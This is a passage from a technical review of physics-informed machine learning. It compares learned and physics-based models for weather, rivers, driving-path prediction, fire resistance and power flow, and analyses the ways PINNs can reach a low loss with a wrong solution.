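The amount of data is the most likely explanation. Frame and colleagues trained each network on all the basins at once, which in the 2023 study meant nine years of records from each of about 530 rivers, or some 4,800 years in total. Li and Zhao trained each of their networks on 15 years at most. A flood that is new to one river may be ordinary for another with similar soil and slopes, so training data from hundreds of rivers may already include a similar flood.

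When data are scarce, the constraint rules out many bad fits, much as a physics loss does, and Frame and colleagues accept that a constraint can help in this situation. With more data, the constraint is no longer needed to rule out those fits, but it still does harm wherever the records don't balance. Li and Zhao's own results show the benefit fading as data increase, and they give much the same explanation.

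The two sets of results aren't a controlled comparison, because the networks differed in size, training settings and how they were tested on extreme conditions. A better experiment would train both types of network on 1, 10, 100 and 500 rivers with the same settings, then test them on the same floods, withheld from training.

An engineer therefore needs to know how many similar systems have been recorded. A carmaker with a large fleet has data from many of them, as Frame and colleagues did. The builder of a new type of reactor has something closer to a short record from one river, so the strongest results for learning from data don't apply.

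### Weather forecasts without equations

Weather forecasting is a difficult case for the rule that known equations should be solved numerically. The equations of air flow are well known, but solving them for the whole planet is slow. Learned models produce forecasts orders of magnitude faster, and some now match or beat physics-based models on standard error scores.

Those scores don't measure whether a forecast obeys physical laws. Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues (2026) checked this separately in *PhysMetrics.Weather*, using ten-day forecasts started on every day of 2020. They tested GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, which learned from data without explicit equations; NeuralGCM, a hybrid that joins networks to a conventional solver; and HRES, ECMWF's physics-based forecast. Dry air can't appear or vanish, so its total mass shouldn't drift. Water and energy enter and leave the atmosphere, so the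 team measured their drift relative to ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather.

| Model | Dry air drift (% per day) | Water drift (% per day) | Energy drift (% per day) | Shortest wavelength kept after ten days (km) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | +0.0003 | −0.10 | −0.010 | 112 |
| NeuralGCM | −0.0001 | +0.02 | +0.003 | 315 |
| GraphCast | −0.0031 | +0.18 | −0.002 | 1,127 |
| Pangu-Weather | +0.0023 | −0.27 | −0.018 | 505 |

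GraphCast loses air about ten times faster than HRES gains it. This violates conservation of mass, an exact law, but the loss over ten days is only about 0.03 per cent. GraphCast's energy drifts less than that of HRES, which solves the physical equations, so solving them doesn't guarantee a better result on every measure. Kasteleyn and colleagues attribute NeuralGCM's low drift to its solver. This is doubtful for dry air, because their calculation used surface pressure from ERA5, and surface pressure largely determines the mass of the air above it.

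The last column measures blurring as the wavelength below which a forecast keeps less than half of the wind energy in ERA5. NeuralGCM stayed at 315 kilometres, the limit of its coarser grid, over the ten days, while GraphCast went from 320 kilometres after twelve hours to 1,127. The training loss encourages blurring because a forecast that puts a storm slightly in the wrong place is penalised twice, once for missing the real storm and once for predicting one where there was none. A blurred average of the possible storms gets a lower squared error, even if no such weather could occur.

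*Assessing the ability of a stretched-grid deep-learning weather prediction model* (Pasquini, Baatsen and colleagues, 2026) compares forecasts of storm Poly, which struck the Netherlands on 5 July 2023. The forecasts came from Bris, a learned model from Norway's weather service, and MEPS, a physics-based model that also has a 2.5-kilometre grid. Bris had the lower average error in wind speed, both near the ground and higher up, while MEPS was generally better on pressure.

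But Bris underestimated the strongest winds. In its six-hour forecast, the highest wind near the ground was 23.5 metres per second, compared with 26.1 in the MEPS forecast and 26.4 in the analysis, the best estimate of what happened. Its 30-hour forecasts for a higher level in the atmosphere understated the strong winds on the storm's southern side by at least 10 metres per second. MEPS would therefore have been more useful to a harbour master, even though Bris had a lower average error in wind speed.

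Bris also disrupted geostrophic balance. Away from the equator and the centres of storms, the force from pressure differences roughly cancels the Coriolis force, which comes from the Earth's rotation, so the pressure pattern nearly determines the wind. In the forecasts from Bris, the wind matched the pressure pattern much less well than in MEPS or the analysis, and the mismatch grew with time. Most of the mismatch disappeared when Pasquini and colleagues averaged the fields over squares about 32 kilometres wide. They attribute it to fine-scale noise in the predicted fields, which creates false slopes in the pressure pattern. The balance is only approximate, so a mismatch doesn't make a forecast impossible, but one this large and systematic is not realistic. They studied only one storm, so other storms may give different results.

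Changing the training loss is a possible alternative to adding equations. According to *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026), most weather models trained on squared error lose energy, while FCN3, trained on a score for probability forecasts, gains it. The choice of loss therefore seems to affect physical realism, even when the loss contains no physics. But gaining energy is also an error, so changing the loss hasn't solved the problem.

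These weather models also rely on physical equations indirectly, through their training data. ERA5, the main training set for most of them, combines observations with a physics-based simulation. Bris learned fine detail from analyses produced with MEPS, the model it was compared with. The equations filled the gaps between weather stations and removed many impossible states before training began. Raw sensor recordings from a machine have not been processed this way, so a network trained on them may do worse than the weather results suggest.

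## Does a low physics loss mean the solution is right?

A low physics loss does not guarantee a correct solution, as the mass on a spring shows. Suppose a PINN trained on x'' + 0.1x' + x = 0 returns x̂ = cos t. This curve meets the initial conditions, starting at 1 with zero velocity. Its physics residual is −0.1 sin t, which has a mean square of only 0.005. But cos t does not decay, so at t = 20 its amplitude is still 1, while that of the real mass has fallen to about 0.37.

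The residual here is exactly the friction term, so the prediction leaves out friction. Friction is weak at any one moment, so leaving it out adds little to the loss, but its effect builds up over time. To get the height of the swings at t = 20 right to within 1 per cent, the friction coefficient must be right to within about 0.001. The mean squared residual would then be about 2 × 10⁻⁷, more than 20,000 times lower than 0.005. An engineer can't tell from the loss alone that it has to be this low. The energy rule doesn't catch this error either, because the energy of cos t stays constant and so never rises.

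A PINN with a higher loss can be more accurate than one with a lower loss. In *Predictive Limitations of Physics-Informed Neural Networks in Vortex Shedding*, Chuang and Barba (2023) trained a PINN on a flow of decaying vortices whose exact solution is known. They tried two learning-rate schedules, and the one that ended with the higher loss gave a slightly more accurate solution at t = 40.

### Losses that are hard to minimise

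Much of the research on PINN failures uses the convection equation,

∂u/∂t + β ∂u/∂z = 0

which carries a pattern along at speed β without changing its shape. If the pattern starts as sin z on a ring of length 2π, the solution is sin(z − βt). Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, found that a PINN learned this for small β, but that its relative error was almost 100 per cent once β passed 10. A network that output zero everywhere would do about as well.

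They attributed the failure to the loss surface, meaning the loss as a function of the network's weights. The surface was smooth for small β but grew more rugged as β rose, so the optimiser got stuck, even though the network was large enough to represent the right answer. Giving the physics term less weight made the surface smoother, but the solutions then violated the equation. Two changes to the training, raising β gradually from a small value and learning one short stretch of time after another, reduced the error by a factor of 10 to 100 in the best cases.

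A later explanation is that rounding stalls the optimiser before it reaches the solution. Networks usually train with 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven significant digits. Switching to 64-bit numbers, which hold about sixteen, fixed training on several standard problems.

Numerical precision can't be the whole explanation, though. Webb, Jerad and Cartis (2026), in *An Optimisation Framework for the Well-Conditioned Training of Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, used an optimiser that accounts for the loss surface's curvature. On Burgers' equation, it reached a relative error of 5 × 10⁻⁷ in under ten seconds with 32-bit numbers, compared with the 7 × 10⁻⁴ that Raissi and colleagues reached in 2017. With 64-bit numbers and a larger network, the error fell to 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ in about six minutes.

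A network can still fail with a good optimiser and high-precision (64-bit) numbers. Morrow, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Expressive Shallow Networks for Physics-Informed Learning*, tried to predict the sound field from a probe vibrating 475,000 times a second in molten metal. Five established network designs failed even with both advantages and 136 values from a conventional solver included in training. A shallow network built from polynomials reduced the error to around 1 per cent. For the higher vibrations of a beam, the shallow network also needed the better optimiser and 64-bit numbers.

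### Low at the collocation points and high between them

An engineer can see from a high loss that a network is stuck. A network that satisfies the equation only at the points used in training is more dangerous, because its loss is low even though its solution may be wrong elsewhere.

It is easy to build such a prediction for the oscillator. Put the collocation points at t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and take

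x̂ = x + A sin³(πt)

where x is the true motion. At every whole number, sin³(πt) is zero and so are its first and second derivatives. The physics residual is therefore zero at every collocation point, and the starting conditions hold too. The total loss is exactly zero for any A. Halfway between the points, however, the prediction is wrong by A. With A = 0.1, the residual there is about 2.9 in size.

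Langer (2026), in *The Ill-Posed Foundations of Physics-Informed Neural Networks and Their Finite-Difference Variants*, proves that this is a general problem. For a wide enough network and any finite set of collocation points, if the loss has a minimum, infinitely many solutions reach it, and some are arbitrarily far from the true one. The theorem shows that these inaccurate solutions exist, but does not establish whether training finds them.

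Experiments suggest that it doesn't always, because the loss can be much lower at the training points than elsewhere. Andersen and Matsubara (2026), in *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting*, trained a PINN on the convection equation with β = 50, using a grid of 400 collocation points, and measured the loss at 10,000 random points not used in training. The training loss fell smoothly to about 0.1 while the test loss stayed large, and the network predicted zero over most of the region. Their plots of areas where the residual was large show it dipping at the collocation points and rising between them. They describe the training loss as close to its global minimum, but 0.1 is high for that description. The plots are better evidence of overfitting, although the paper's text and captions disagree about which equation some of them show.

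Andersen and Matsubara's second experiment tested the precision explanation on the wave equation, which describes a vibrating string. Earlier researchers had reported success with 64-bit numbers and a 101 by 101 grid (10,201 points). Andersen and Matsubara kept the 64-bit numbers but cut the grid to 12 by 12 (144 points). Training failed, and the residual again had minima exactly at the collocation points. The earlier success therefore depended partly on a grid too dense for the network to fit point by point.

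Their remedy adds a penalty on the slope of the residual r:

Lₚ + (λ/2)|∇r|²

with similar terms for the starting and edge conditions. In the oscillator example with A = 0.1, the residual is zero at each collocation point but its slope there is 18.6, so the penalty would be large. On the wave equation, adding it to the same 144-point run turned failure into success. On convection, an ordinary penalty on large weights also removed the failure, but training took longer and the test loss stayed higher.

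They then compared PINNs with and without the slope penalty, all using 64-bit numbers. The Allen-Cahn equation in the last row describes how two materials separate, with sharp boundaries between them.

| Equation | Points, no penalty | Training loss, no penalty | Relative error, no penalty | Points, with penalty | Relative error, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convection | 10,403 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.7% | 800 | 0.0005% |
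| Reaction | 10,403 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.0% | 456 | 0.003% |
| Wave | 10,504 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.8% | 444 | 0.04% |
| Allen-Cahn | 10,504 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.5% | 4,396 | 0.04% |

Without the penalty, the wave equation had about four times the training loss of the reaction equation but about a sixth of the error. A loss of 10⁻⁵ can therefore correspond to different errors for different equations.

The slope penalty doesn't rule out a wrong answer. Replacing sin³ with sin⁴ in the oscillator example makes both the residual and its slope zero at every collocation point. The paper's title also claims too much. On the Allen-Cahn equation with 32-bit numbers, the training and test losses both stayed high, and switching to 64-bit numbers fixed the problem. Andersen and Matsubara accept that this was an optimisation difficulty but don't count it as a failure mode.

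Webb and colleagues disagree, arguing that overfitting is not a genuine concern for PINNs because the networks don't depend on real data. But their results don't contradict the 144-point experiment, because their method samples collocation points very densely, which makes overfitting much harder.

Many PINN users draw new collocation points during training instead of using a fixed grid. *Finite basis physics-informed neural networks with hard constraints for viscous fluid flow* (2026) calls this a well-established way to prevent overfitting. Ganeshram and colleagues resampled points in their search for a fluid singularity, adding them where the residual was largest. They changed the points less often when using a curvature-based optimiser, because such optimisers rely on earlier steps and are more easily disrupted by new points.

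### Solutions that satisfy the equation but are not the wanted one

New points can't help if the wrong answer satisfies the equation almost everywhere. A spring without friction obeys x'' + x = 0, and a mass that never moves satisfies this exactly. Only the starting condition, x = 1, rules it out. Now take

x̂ = (1 + t)e⁻ᵗ

which starts at 1 with zero velocity, sinks to 0.04 by t = 5 and stays near zero from then on. The real mass swings for ever. The residual, 2te⁻ᵗ, is large only near the start, so its mean square over 200 time units is 0.005, the same as for cos t in the first example. Over 400 time units it would be half as much. Asking for a longer prediction makes the wrong answer look better.

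A state that never changes by itself, like the mass at rest, is a fixed point. Every fixed point is a global minimum of the physics loss, and a PINN that comes close to one in training can get stuck there (*Regularizing PINNs against Unstable Fixed Points*, Signal Processing and Speech Communication Laboratory, 2026). This matters most when the fixed point is unstable, like a pendulum balanced upside down, because a real system would soon leave it.

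*Mitigating Propagation Failures in Physics-informed Neural Networks using Retain-Resample-Release (R3) Sampling* (2022) suggests how a wrong solution can have a low physics loss. During training, the correct solution has to spread inwards from the initial and boundary conditions. If points further inside settle on a trivial solution first, they pull their neighbours towards it. The residual is then low in both the correct and trivial regions and high in a narrow band between them, which a sparse set of collocation points can easily miss.

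Flow past a cylinder is a well-documented case in engineering. The flow depends on the Reynolds number, which compares the fluid's inertia with its viscosity. The wake is steady at a Reynolds number of 40, but at 200 vortices break away from alternate sides of the cylinder (vortex shedding), pushing it from side to side. Predicting this matters for tall or thin structures in wind or water.

Chuang and Barba trained PINNs at both Reynolds numbers. At a Reynolds number of 40, the PINN's drag coefficient was 1.60, compared with 1.63 from their conventional solver. At 200, the PINN matched the solver until vortex shedding began at about t = 75, but after that the PINN's wake stayed steady. Its drag coefficient was 0.95, the same as that of a PINN trained on the equations for steady flow, while the solver's was 1.38. A shortage of collocation points can hardly be the reason, since training drew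 on 256 million. The PINN took 31 hours to train on a modern graphics card, while the solver needed 1.7 hours on a card five generations older.

The PINN's loss ended higher than that of the steady version, so this isn't a clean example of a low loss with a wrong answer. The error is also partly excusable, because the set-up is symmetric about a line through the cylinder, and a mathematically exact solution would stay symmetric and never shed vortices. Real flows shed because they are never perfectly symmetric, and small numerical errors probably have the same effect in the solver. Minimizing the physics loss therefore did not push the network towards the flow that actually occurs.

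That explanation doesn't apply to their third PINN, which also received 16 snapshots from the solver, spanning about three cycles of shedding. It reproduced the vortices only for the times covered by the snapshots. Four time units after the last snapshot, it had stopped producing new vortices and the wake was returning to the steady pattern. Chuang and Barba suggest that networks may learn slow changes more easily than fast ones. The cylinder test by Raissi and colleagues avoided this problem because their velocity readings covered the whole period.

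### Pseudo-time stepping

Wang, Koohy and colleagues (2026), in *When PINNs Go Wrong*, argue that such failures stem from the loss itself, which can be small for a wrong solution, and not just from difficulty optimising it. They recommend pseudo-time stepping, which *TSONN* (2023) had brought into PINN training from conventional solvers.

Suppose the aim is to find a state where N[u] = 0. Pseudo-time stepping adds an artificial time τ and lets u drift according to ∂u/∂τ = −N[u] until it stops changing. In a PINN, each stage of training minimises the square of

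(û_new − û_old)/Δτ + N[û_new]

where û_old is the network's output from the previous stage, held fixed. As training settles down, the first term vanishes and only the ordinary residual remains.

A population x that grows at the rate x(1 − x) illustrates the effect of pseudo-time stepping. It has an unstable fixed point at 0 and a stable one at 1. The ordinary loss is the square of x(1 − x), and an optimiser that starts at x = 0.3 and takes small steps downhill ends at 0, the wrong fixed point. With pseudo-time steps of Δτ = 1, the loss becomes (x_new² − x_old)², so each pseudo-time step replaces x with its square root. The value goes from 0.3 to 0.55, 0.74 and 0.86, and approaches 1.

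The result depends heavily on the step size. With Δτ = 10 the first term is too weak, and the same optimiser goes from 0.3 to −0.03 and then settles at 0. The ordinary residual ends at zero for both step sizes, so the loss can't show which one worked. Wang, Koohy and colleagues likewise could not reliably tune the step size in real PINNs from the training loss. Their method estimates how strongly the residual responds to local changes in the solution and takes the largest step that keeps the process stable. They report better accuracy and robustness across a varied set of equations.

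They also found that pseudo-time stepping needs new collocation points during training to reveal and avoid spurious solutions. But in *SPARK* (2026), which applied pseudo-time stepping to steady fluid flow, the residual stayed large near the walls at Reynolds numbers of 5,000 and 10,000. Training for those two cases also required rebalancing the loss terms and adding points where the residual was largest.

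### Training in the order of time

A basic PINN fits all times at once, even though an early mistake affects everything after it. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CI-PINN*, give a bound that makes this precise. If E(t) is the total squared error at time t and R(s) the total squared residual at time s, then

E(t) ≤ e^((α+1)t) E(0) + ∫₀ᵗ e^((α+1)(t−s)) R(s) ds

where α is zero or more and limits how fast the system can drive two solutions apart. Even with α = 0, a residual at s = 1 counts about 8,100 times as much as the same residual at s = 10. The ordinary physics loss gives them equal weight.

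This bound is far too loose to serve as an error estimate. For the cos t example at t = 20, it allows a squared error of nearly two million, when the true value is about 0.4. But the point about early residuals holds in practice. On the Allen-Cahn equation, the residual of Feng and colleagues' standard PINN peaked sharply near the start. The solution error then rose quickly and stayed large, even though the residual later fell.

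The simplest remedy is to train on one short time interval, then use the solution at its end as the initial condition for the next. *A unified scalable framework for causal sweeping strategies for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2023) reports that this fixed a convection problem in which an ordinary PINN's prediction collapsed to zero at later times. Causal weighting uses a single network for the whole period, but gives later collocation points little weight until the loss at earlier times is low.

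Feng and colleagues instead changed the network so that each layer combines its value at the current time with an integral over earlier times. Their network outperformed a standard PINN, especially with few collocation points, and was competitive with causal weighting. None of these methods would necessarily correct cos t, whose residual is small from the beginning and never has a peak.

### Checks to ask for

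The easiest check is to calculate the residual at many points not used in training. This would immediately expose the error in the sin³ example. Plotting the residual against time and looking at each loss term separately also helps, because *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) warns that a small total can hide violated boundary conditions and narrow spikes. The plot would show the peak in the residual of (1 + t)e⁻ᵗ. But cos t would pass, because its residual is about as small at new points as at the training points.

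A single training run is also weak evidence. Morrow and colleagues report the median of five runs from different random weights, and found that designs which generally failed could occasionally do better. In the work on fluid singularities, runs with equally small residuals gave different results, which revealed errors that the residuals did not show. Agreement between runs is less informative, because they can all converge to the same wrong solution. For example, the steady and unsteady PINNs of Chuang and Barba both gave the same wrong drag coefficient of 0.95.

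Comparing a PINN with a conventional solver would catch every failure described here, provided that the comparison covers the full period and the hardest conditions in which anyone will use the model. Chuang and Barba's PINN would have passed a test that stopped at t = 50, or one confined to a Reynolds number of 40. The comparison is especially useful when the PINN has estimated an unknown coefficient, because an engineer can put that coefficient into the solver and check whether the result reproduces the measurements. Where no solver is available, a proven limit on the residual also covers the regions between collocation points, but someone still has to show that a residual of that size means a small error. If the equation is wrong, a solver and a well-trained PINN will both give the same wrong answer.

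## Do physical constraints reduce impossible predictions in practice?

Hard constraints remove the violations they cover, while penalties remove only some of them. The most detailed counts of violations come from research on self-driving cars, which must predict where other road users will go over the next few seconds. It is less clear whether fewer violations also make predictions more accurate or safer.

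### Impossible paths on the road

Abouelazm, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary-Guided Trajectory Prediction for Road Aware and Physically Feasible Autonomous Driving*, counted violations of physical limits in predictions on Argoverse 2, a public collection of 250,000 recorded traffic scenes. A model sees the first five seconds of a scene and predicts the next six seconds in 60 steps of 0.1 seconds each. The team classed a step as infeasible if it required acceleration or braking of more than 8 m/s², or a turn with a radius of less than 3.3 metres.

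The starting point was HPTR, a transformer (the network design also used in chatbots) with no built-in limits on motion. One constrained version adds a kinematic layer, which turns predicted controls into a path. The proposed model has such a layer and also keeps the path between the mapped road edges. All the models output several possible paths, so the usual scores include both the error of the best of six paths and the error of the path with the highest predicted probability.

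| | Infeasible steps | Paths with an infeasible step | Average error, best of six (m) | Final error, most likely path (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPTR | 15.6% | 89.1% | 0.88 | 5.60 |
| HPTR + kinematic layer | not reported | not reported | 1.10 | 6.12 |
| HPTR + kinematic layer + road edges | 0% | 0% | 0.95 | 5.51 |
| Recorded paths | 10.0% | 28.9% | – | – |

The zeros follow from the design, because the layer enforces the same limits that the test checks. Some paths may still be physically impossible, because a fixed limit on turning, as in the bicycle model, doesn't account for tyre grip at speed.

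The 89.1 per cent violation rate is also less alarming than it sounds, because one bad step in 60 is enough to fail a path. When acceleration is calculated from positions a tenth of a second apart, an error of 4 centimetres in a single position can produce a false acceleration of 8 m/s². Small errors in the predicted position of a nearly stationary car can also make it appear to turn on the spot. In their 2019 tests of a kinematic layer, Cui and colleagues attributed most of the infeasible paths to vehicles that were moving slowly or stopping. The violation rate counts a 4-centimetre wobble in a parked car's predicted position the same as a jump into another lane, although a planner can safely ignore only the wobble.

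### Recordings that break the limits too

One in ten recorded steps also fails the test. *TPK*, a companion study on the same data, reports recorded accelerations of up to 202 m/s² for vehicles, about 20 g, and 31 m/s² for pedestrians. No road user accelerated that hard, so the errors must come from the sensors or the tracking software.

Accuracy scores measure the distance to these recordings, so they penalise a model that does not reproduce their errors. Abouelazm and colleagues estimated this penalty by making a kinematic model follow each recorded path as closely as its limits allowed. The model was still off by 0.21 metres on average and by 0.59 metres at the end of the path. They treat these figures as the lowest error that any model with such limits could reach. *TPK* reports almost the same figures, but its method chooses the best control one step at a time. Planning several steps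 ahead might bring the model closer to the recordings, so the true minimum may be lower.

Both teams suggest that HPTR breaks the limits because it has learned to copy the noise in its training data. This explanation fits turning, where 25.2 per cent of recorded paths and 37.2 per cent of HPTR's paths contain a violation. It fits acceleration less well, where the figures are 11.9 and 60.5 per cent. HPTR must be adding jitter of its own, probably because nothing in its design ties one position to the next. Training also affects how often HPTR breaks the limits. In *TPK*, the official HPTR broke them in 17.3 per cent of steps, compared with 26.7 per cent for a copy trained for less time with a different loss.

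Enforcing feasibility increases prediction error by an amount that looks small for driving but can greatly affect a competition ranking. The guarantee raised the average error of Abouelazm's model by 7 centimetres. *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) reports that less than 15 centimetres separates the top 100 entries on the Argoverse 2 leaderboard. A team that enforces feasibility could therefore drop dozens of places, partly because its model does not reproduce sensor errors in the data.

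### Pedestrians and cyclists

*TPK* extends the kinematic layer to pedestrians and cyclists, and again reduces infeasible steps to zero. These are its average errors, in metres, for the best of six paths:

| Road user | No constraint | Kinematic layer only | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 0.96 | 1.21 | 1.03 |
| Pedestrians | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Cyclists | 1.07 | 1.46 | 1.42 |

The full model also has separate layers for each type of road user and a rule about which neighbours matter most. *TPK* describes the overall loss of accuracy as slight, which is fair for vehicles and pedestrians, but the error for cyclists rose by a third. Only 2 per cent of the scenes are about cyclists, so the network may have had too few examples to learn their controls.

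In the pedestrian results, accuracy depended heavily on the choice of constraint. A unicycle model, which can move only in the direction it faces, missed the recorded paths by 0.52 metres on average even when used to track them, because people can step sideways. A model that limits acceleration equally in all directions followed the same paths to within a millimetre. Its limits are loose, allowing speeds of up to 10 metres per second, which is a sprint. They barely reduce accuracy because they exclude almost none of the recorded pedestrian motion.

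### Staying on the road

Abouelazm and colleagues also report a much larger improvement in a test called scene attack, in which they bent the roads in 100 scenes into shapes the models hadn't seen. In this test, 66 per cent of HPTR's paths left the road at some point, compared with 1 per cent of their own model's.

This improvement comes from the map. A car can drive into a field without breaking any law of physics, and limits on acceleration and turning don't contain any information about where the road is. The model computes each point of its path as a weighted average of a point on the left edge of the road and one on the right, with weights that sum to one, so the path stays between the edges.

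For left U-turns, which were absent from the training data, adding the kinematic layer alone to HPTR raised the final error of the best of six paths from 20.2 to 28.0 metres. Adding the road edges then reduced it to 3.8 metres. However, a model that always keeps cars on the road can't predict that one is about to leave it.

Researchers often use "feasibility" for both staying on the road and moving in a way the vehicle physically can, so a feasibility score may measure either one. *LAMP* (2026) reports large gains on Argoverse 2, but its measures cover the drivable area, lane layout and traffic rules. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) defines the off-road rate and kinematic feasibility separately.

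### Earlier counts

The first kinematic layers also reduced impossible predictions. Cui and colleagues trained networks on 240 hours of driving in American cities and counted a predicted path as infeasible if it turned more tightly than the vehicle could (a radius of about 3 metres for a midsize car). Between 21 and 27 per cent of the paths from their four unconstrained networks were infeasible, while the network with a kinematic layer produced no infeasible paths.

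That layer did not reduce accuracy. After six seconds, its position error was 4.21 metres, compared with 4.25 for the standard unconstrained network, and its heading error was 4.9 degrees instead of 7.7. This is probably because the team had cleaned its recordings with tracking software based on the same vehicle equations. The recorded paths were smoother than those in Argoverse 2 and already close to what the layer assumed, so the constrained network lost little accuracy by being unable to reproduce sensor noise.

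Song, Luan and colleagues (2021) used a different kind of hard constraint in *Learning to Predict Vehicle Trajectories with Model-based Planning*. A conventional motion planner generated an average of 484 drivable paths for each vehicle, and a network chose among them. On the first version of Argoverse, 16.5 per cent of the paths from LaneGCN, a leading network at the time, turned too tightly. So did 43.5 and 86.4 per cent of the paths from two simpler learned models, but none from Song's model. Song's model missed the final position by more than 2 metres in 11.5 per cent of scenes, compared with 16.3 per cent for LaneGCN, although its average error along the path was higher (1.22 metres compared with 0.87).

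These rates aren't comparable with those for HPTR, because Song and colleagues tested only turning and predicted only three seconds ahead. Their results do show that a perfect feasibility score doesn't guarantee accurate predictions. A model that assumed every car would continue at constant velocity never made an infeasible prediction, but it missed the final position in 82 per cent of scenes.

### A penalty for fire-resistance predictions

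Poudel and Kandel (2026), in *Physics-guided neural network with an asymmetric safety loss for fire resistance prediction*, tested soft constraints on a network that predicts how many minutes an insulated concrete beam strengthened with a glued-on polymer will survive in a fire. Overestimating that time can kill people. They trained and tested the network on 21,386 simulated fires. It outputs a single time instead of a rollout, but they measured violations unusually well.

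The loss includes individual physical rules rather than a complete equation. Six of them, which make up most of the physics, specify the direction in which an input can change a beam's survival time. For example, thicker insulation can't shorten it, and a heavier load can't lengthen it. Automatic differentiation gives the slope of the prediction with respect to each input, and the loss penalises slopes with the wrong sign. Other penalties discourage negative survival times and require a beam loaded beyond its full strength to fail within five minutes. The data contain no such beams, so training checks that rule at artificial collocation points.

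Separately, Poudel and Kandel made the loss asymmetric, penalizing overestimates of survival time four times as heavily as underestimates. This change encodes caution but no physics. They trained networks with each change alone, with both, and with neither, using five random starts for each combination.

To measure violations, they increased one input at a time by a quarter of its standard deviation. They counted a beam as a violation if any of the six increases moved the prediction the wrong way by more than half a minute. The last two columns give R² and the share of beams whose survival time the network overestimated. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average.

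| Network | Violation rate | Violation rate, heaviest loads | R² | Overestimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 67.7% | 56.5% | 0.870 | 49.1% |
| Asymmetric loss only | 36.7% | 27.2% | 0.793 | 30.0% |
| Physics only | 16.4% | 8.6% | 0.877 | 48.5% |
| Both | 6.6% | 0.2% | 0.797 | 30.2% |

The physics penalties cut the violation rate by about three-quarters without reducing accuracy, which is a good result for a soft constraint. But they hardly changed the share of overestimates, and the worst overestimate stayed above 260 minutes. A network can respond correctly to extra insulation and still overestimate by four hours. The reduction in unsafe errors came from the asymmetric loss.

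The asymmetric loss also reduced violations, although it contains no physics. Poudel and Kandel think this may be because it makes the network respond less to its inputs. If so, part of the improvement is less useful than it looks, because a network that ignored its inputs would have no violations.

They then tried the networks on 50 real furnace tests. The simulations had covered only a narrow range of material strengths, and none of the 50 beams fell entirely within it. With the raw inputs, the network with both changes overestimated one beam's survival time by 325 minutes. With every input clipped to its training range, its worst overestimate fell to 32 minutes, compared with 210 for the network with neither change and 145 for the one with physics only. However, 40 of the beams lay far outside the training range, and on those no model did better than predicting the average, including the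 network with both changes, despite its low rate of violations in simulation.

### Power that doesn't balance

A penalty worked much less well on power grids. Operators need to know how power will flow if a line fails, and conventional solvers can be slow when there are thousands of cases to check. In *Study Design and Demystification of Physics Informed Neural Networks for Power Flow Simulation*, Leyli-abadi, Marot and Picault (2025) trained networks to predict the voltage angle at each node (a junction in the grid). These angles determine the flow along every line. The power entering each node must equal the power leaving it. They measured the average imbalance at the nodes as a percentage, which gives the size of the error, not the share of predictions with an error.

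| Method | Imbalance, 14 substations | Same grid, two lines out | Imbalance, 36 substations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 40% | 47% | 50% |
| Network with a penalty | 35% | 42% | 45% |
| Network, then balancing steps | 1% | 13% | 20% |
| Balancing steps alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On the smaller grid, the penalty removed only about an eighth of the imbalance, and the average error in the angles became six times larger. On the larger grid, that error became seven times larger. Leyli-abadi and colleagues conclude that adding physics, including as a penalty, improved most of their measures, but in their own results the penalised network was less accurate. That network also had a different output layer, so the penalty may not be the only cause of the difference. They gave the data and the physics equal weight in the loss, and a different balance might have worked better.

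The balancing steps are a hard-coded physical procedure, and such a procedure guarantees that the result obeys the physical law only if it runs until it converges. Each step sets the angle at every node to the value that would balance that node's power, given the latest angles at its neighbours. The smaller grid took 100 steps to solve from a starting point of zero. It came close to a solution after 60 steps from the network's guess, which made the hybrid about twice as fast as the conventional solver. When two lines failed at once, which never happened in training, the guess was worse and 60 steps were not enough.

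*Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) also measures this trade-off. A network followed by a complete power-flow calculation met power demand every time and ran 40 to 140 times faster than the conventional solver. A network that predicted voltages directly left small imbalances but ran at least 6,780 times faster than the solver.

### Does the law itself improve accuracy?

A constrained model may be more accurate for reasons unrelated to the law it enforces. In *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) analyzed the components of networks that learn an energy and derive the motion from it. They trained these networks on simulated pendulums with several links or springs, then ran rollouts 20 times as long as those used in training.

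The Hamiltonian networks gave more accurate rollouts than plain neural ODEs. But when the error in the true energy was plotted against the rollout error, both types of network fell along the same line. A neural ODE conserved energy as well as a Hamiltonian network did when their rollouts were equally accurate.

The explanation is that a Hamiltonian network conserves only its learned energy, and small errors in the slopes of that energy can add up to a large error in its value. For any model of a frictionless system, the true energy H changes at the rate ∇H·e, where e is the error in the predicted rate of change. After a time T, the energy error is therefore at most

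T × (largest e) × (largest slope of H)

For the frictionless mass on a spring with energy 0.5, the largest slope is about 1. If e never exceeds 0.001, the energy can drift by at most about 0.1 in 100 time units, whether or not the network is Hamiltonian. In the experiments, the energy error of both types of network grew roughly in proportion to time.

However, comparing networks with equal rollout errors may hide some of the benefit of physical constraints. A model that gains energy also drifts off the true path, so its rollout error already includes the effect of its energy error. In the spring test by Greydanus and colleagues, the two networks predicted rates of change about equally well, but the Hamiltonian network had a far lower energy error.

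A second experiment avoids this problem. Gruver and colleagues gave a neural ODE a penalty for departing from Hamiltonian form and varied its strength. Even the best setting barely changed long rollouts, and on some systems the networks closest to Hamiltonian form predicted worse.

A much simpler piece of physics did help. A plain neural ODE predicts the rates of change of position and velocity separately, so its predicted rate of change of position may differ from the velocity. Gruver and colleagues set the two equal and had the network predict only the acceleration, which closed most of the gap. The remaining gap was mainly on pendulums described by joint angles, where the formula for the energy is much simpler than the one for the acceleration and therefore easier to learn. On spring pendulums, described by ordinary coordinates, the gap disappeared.

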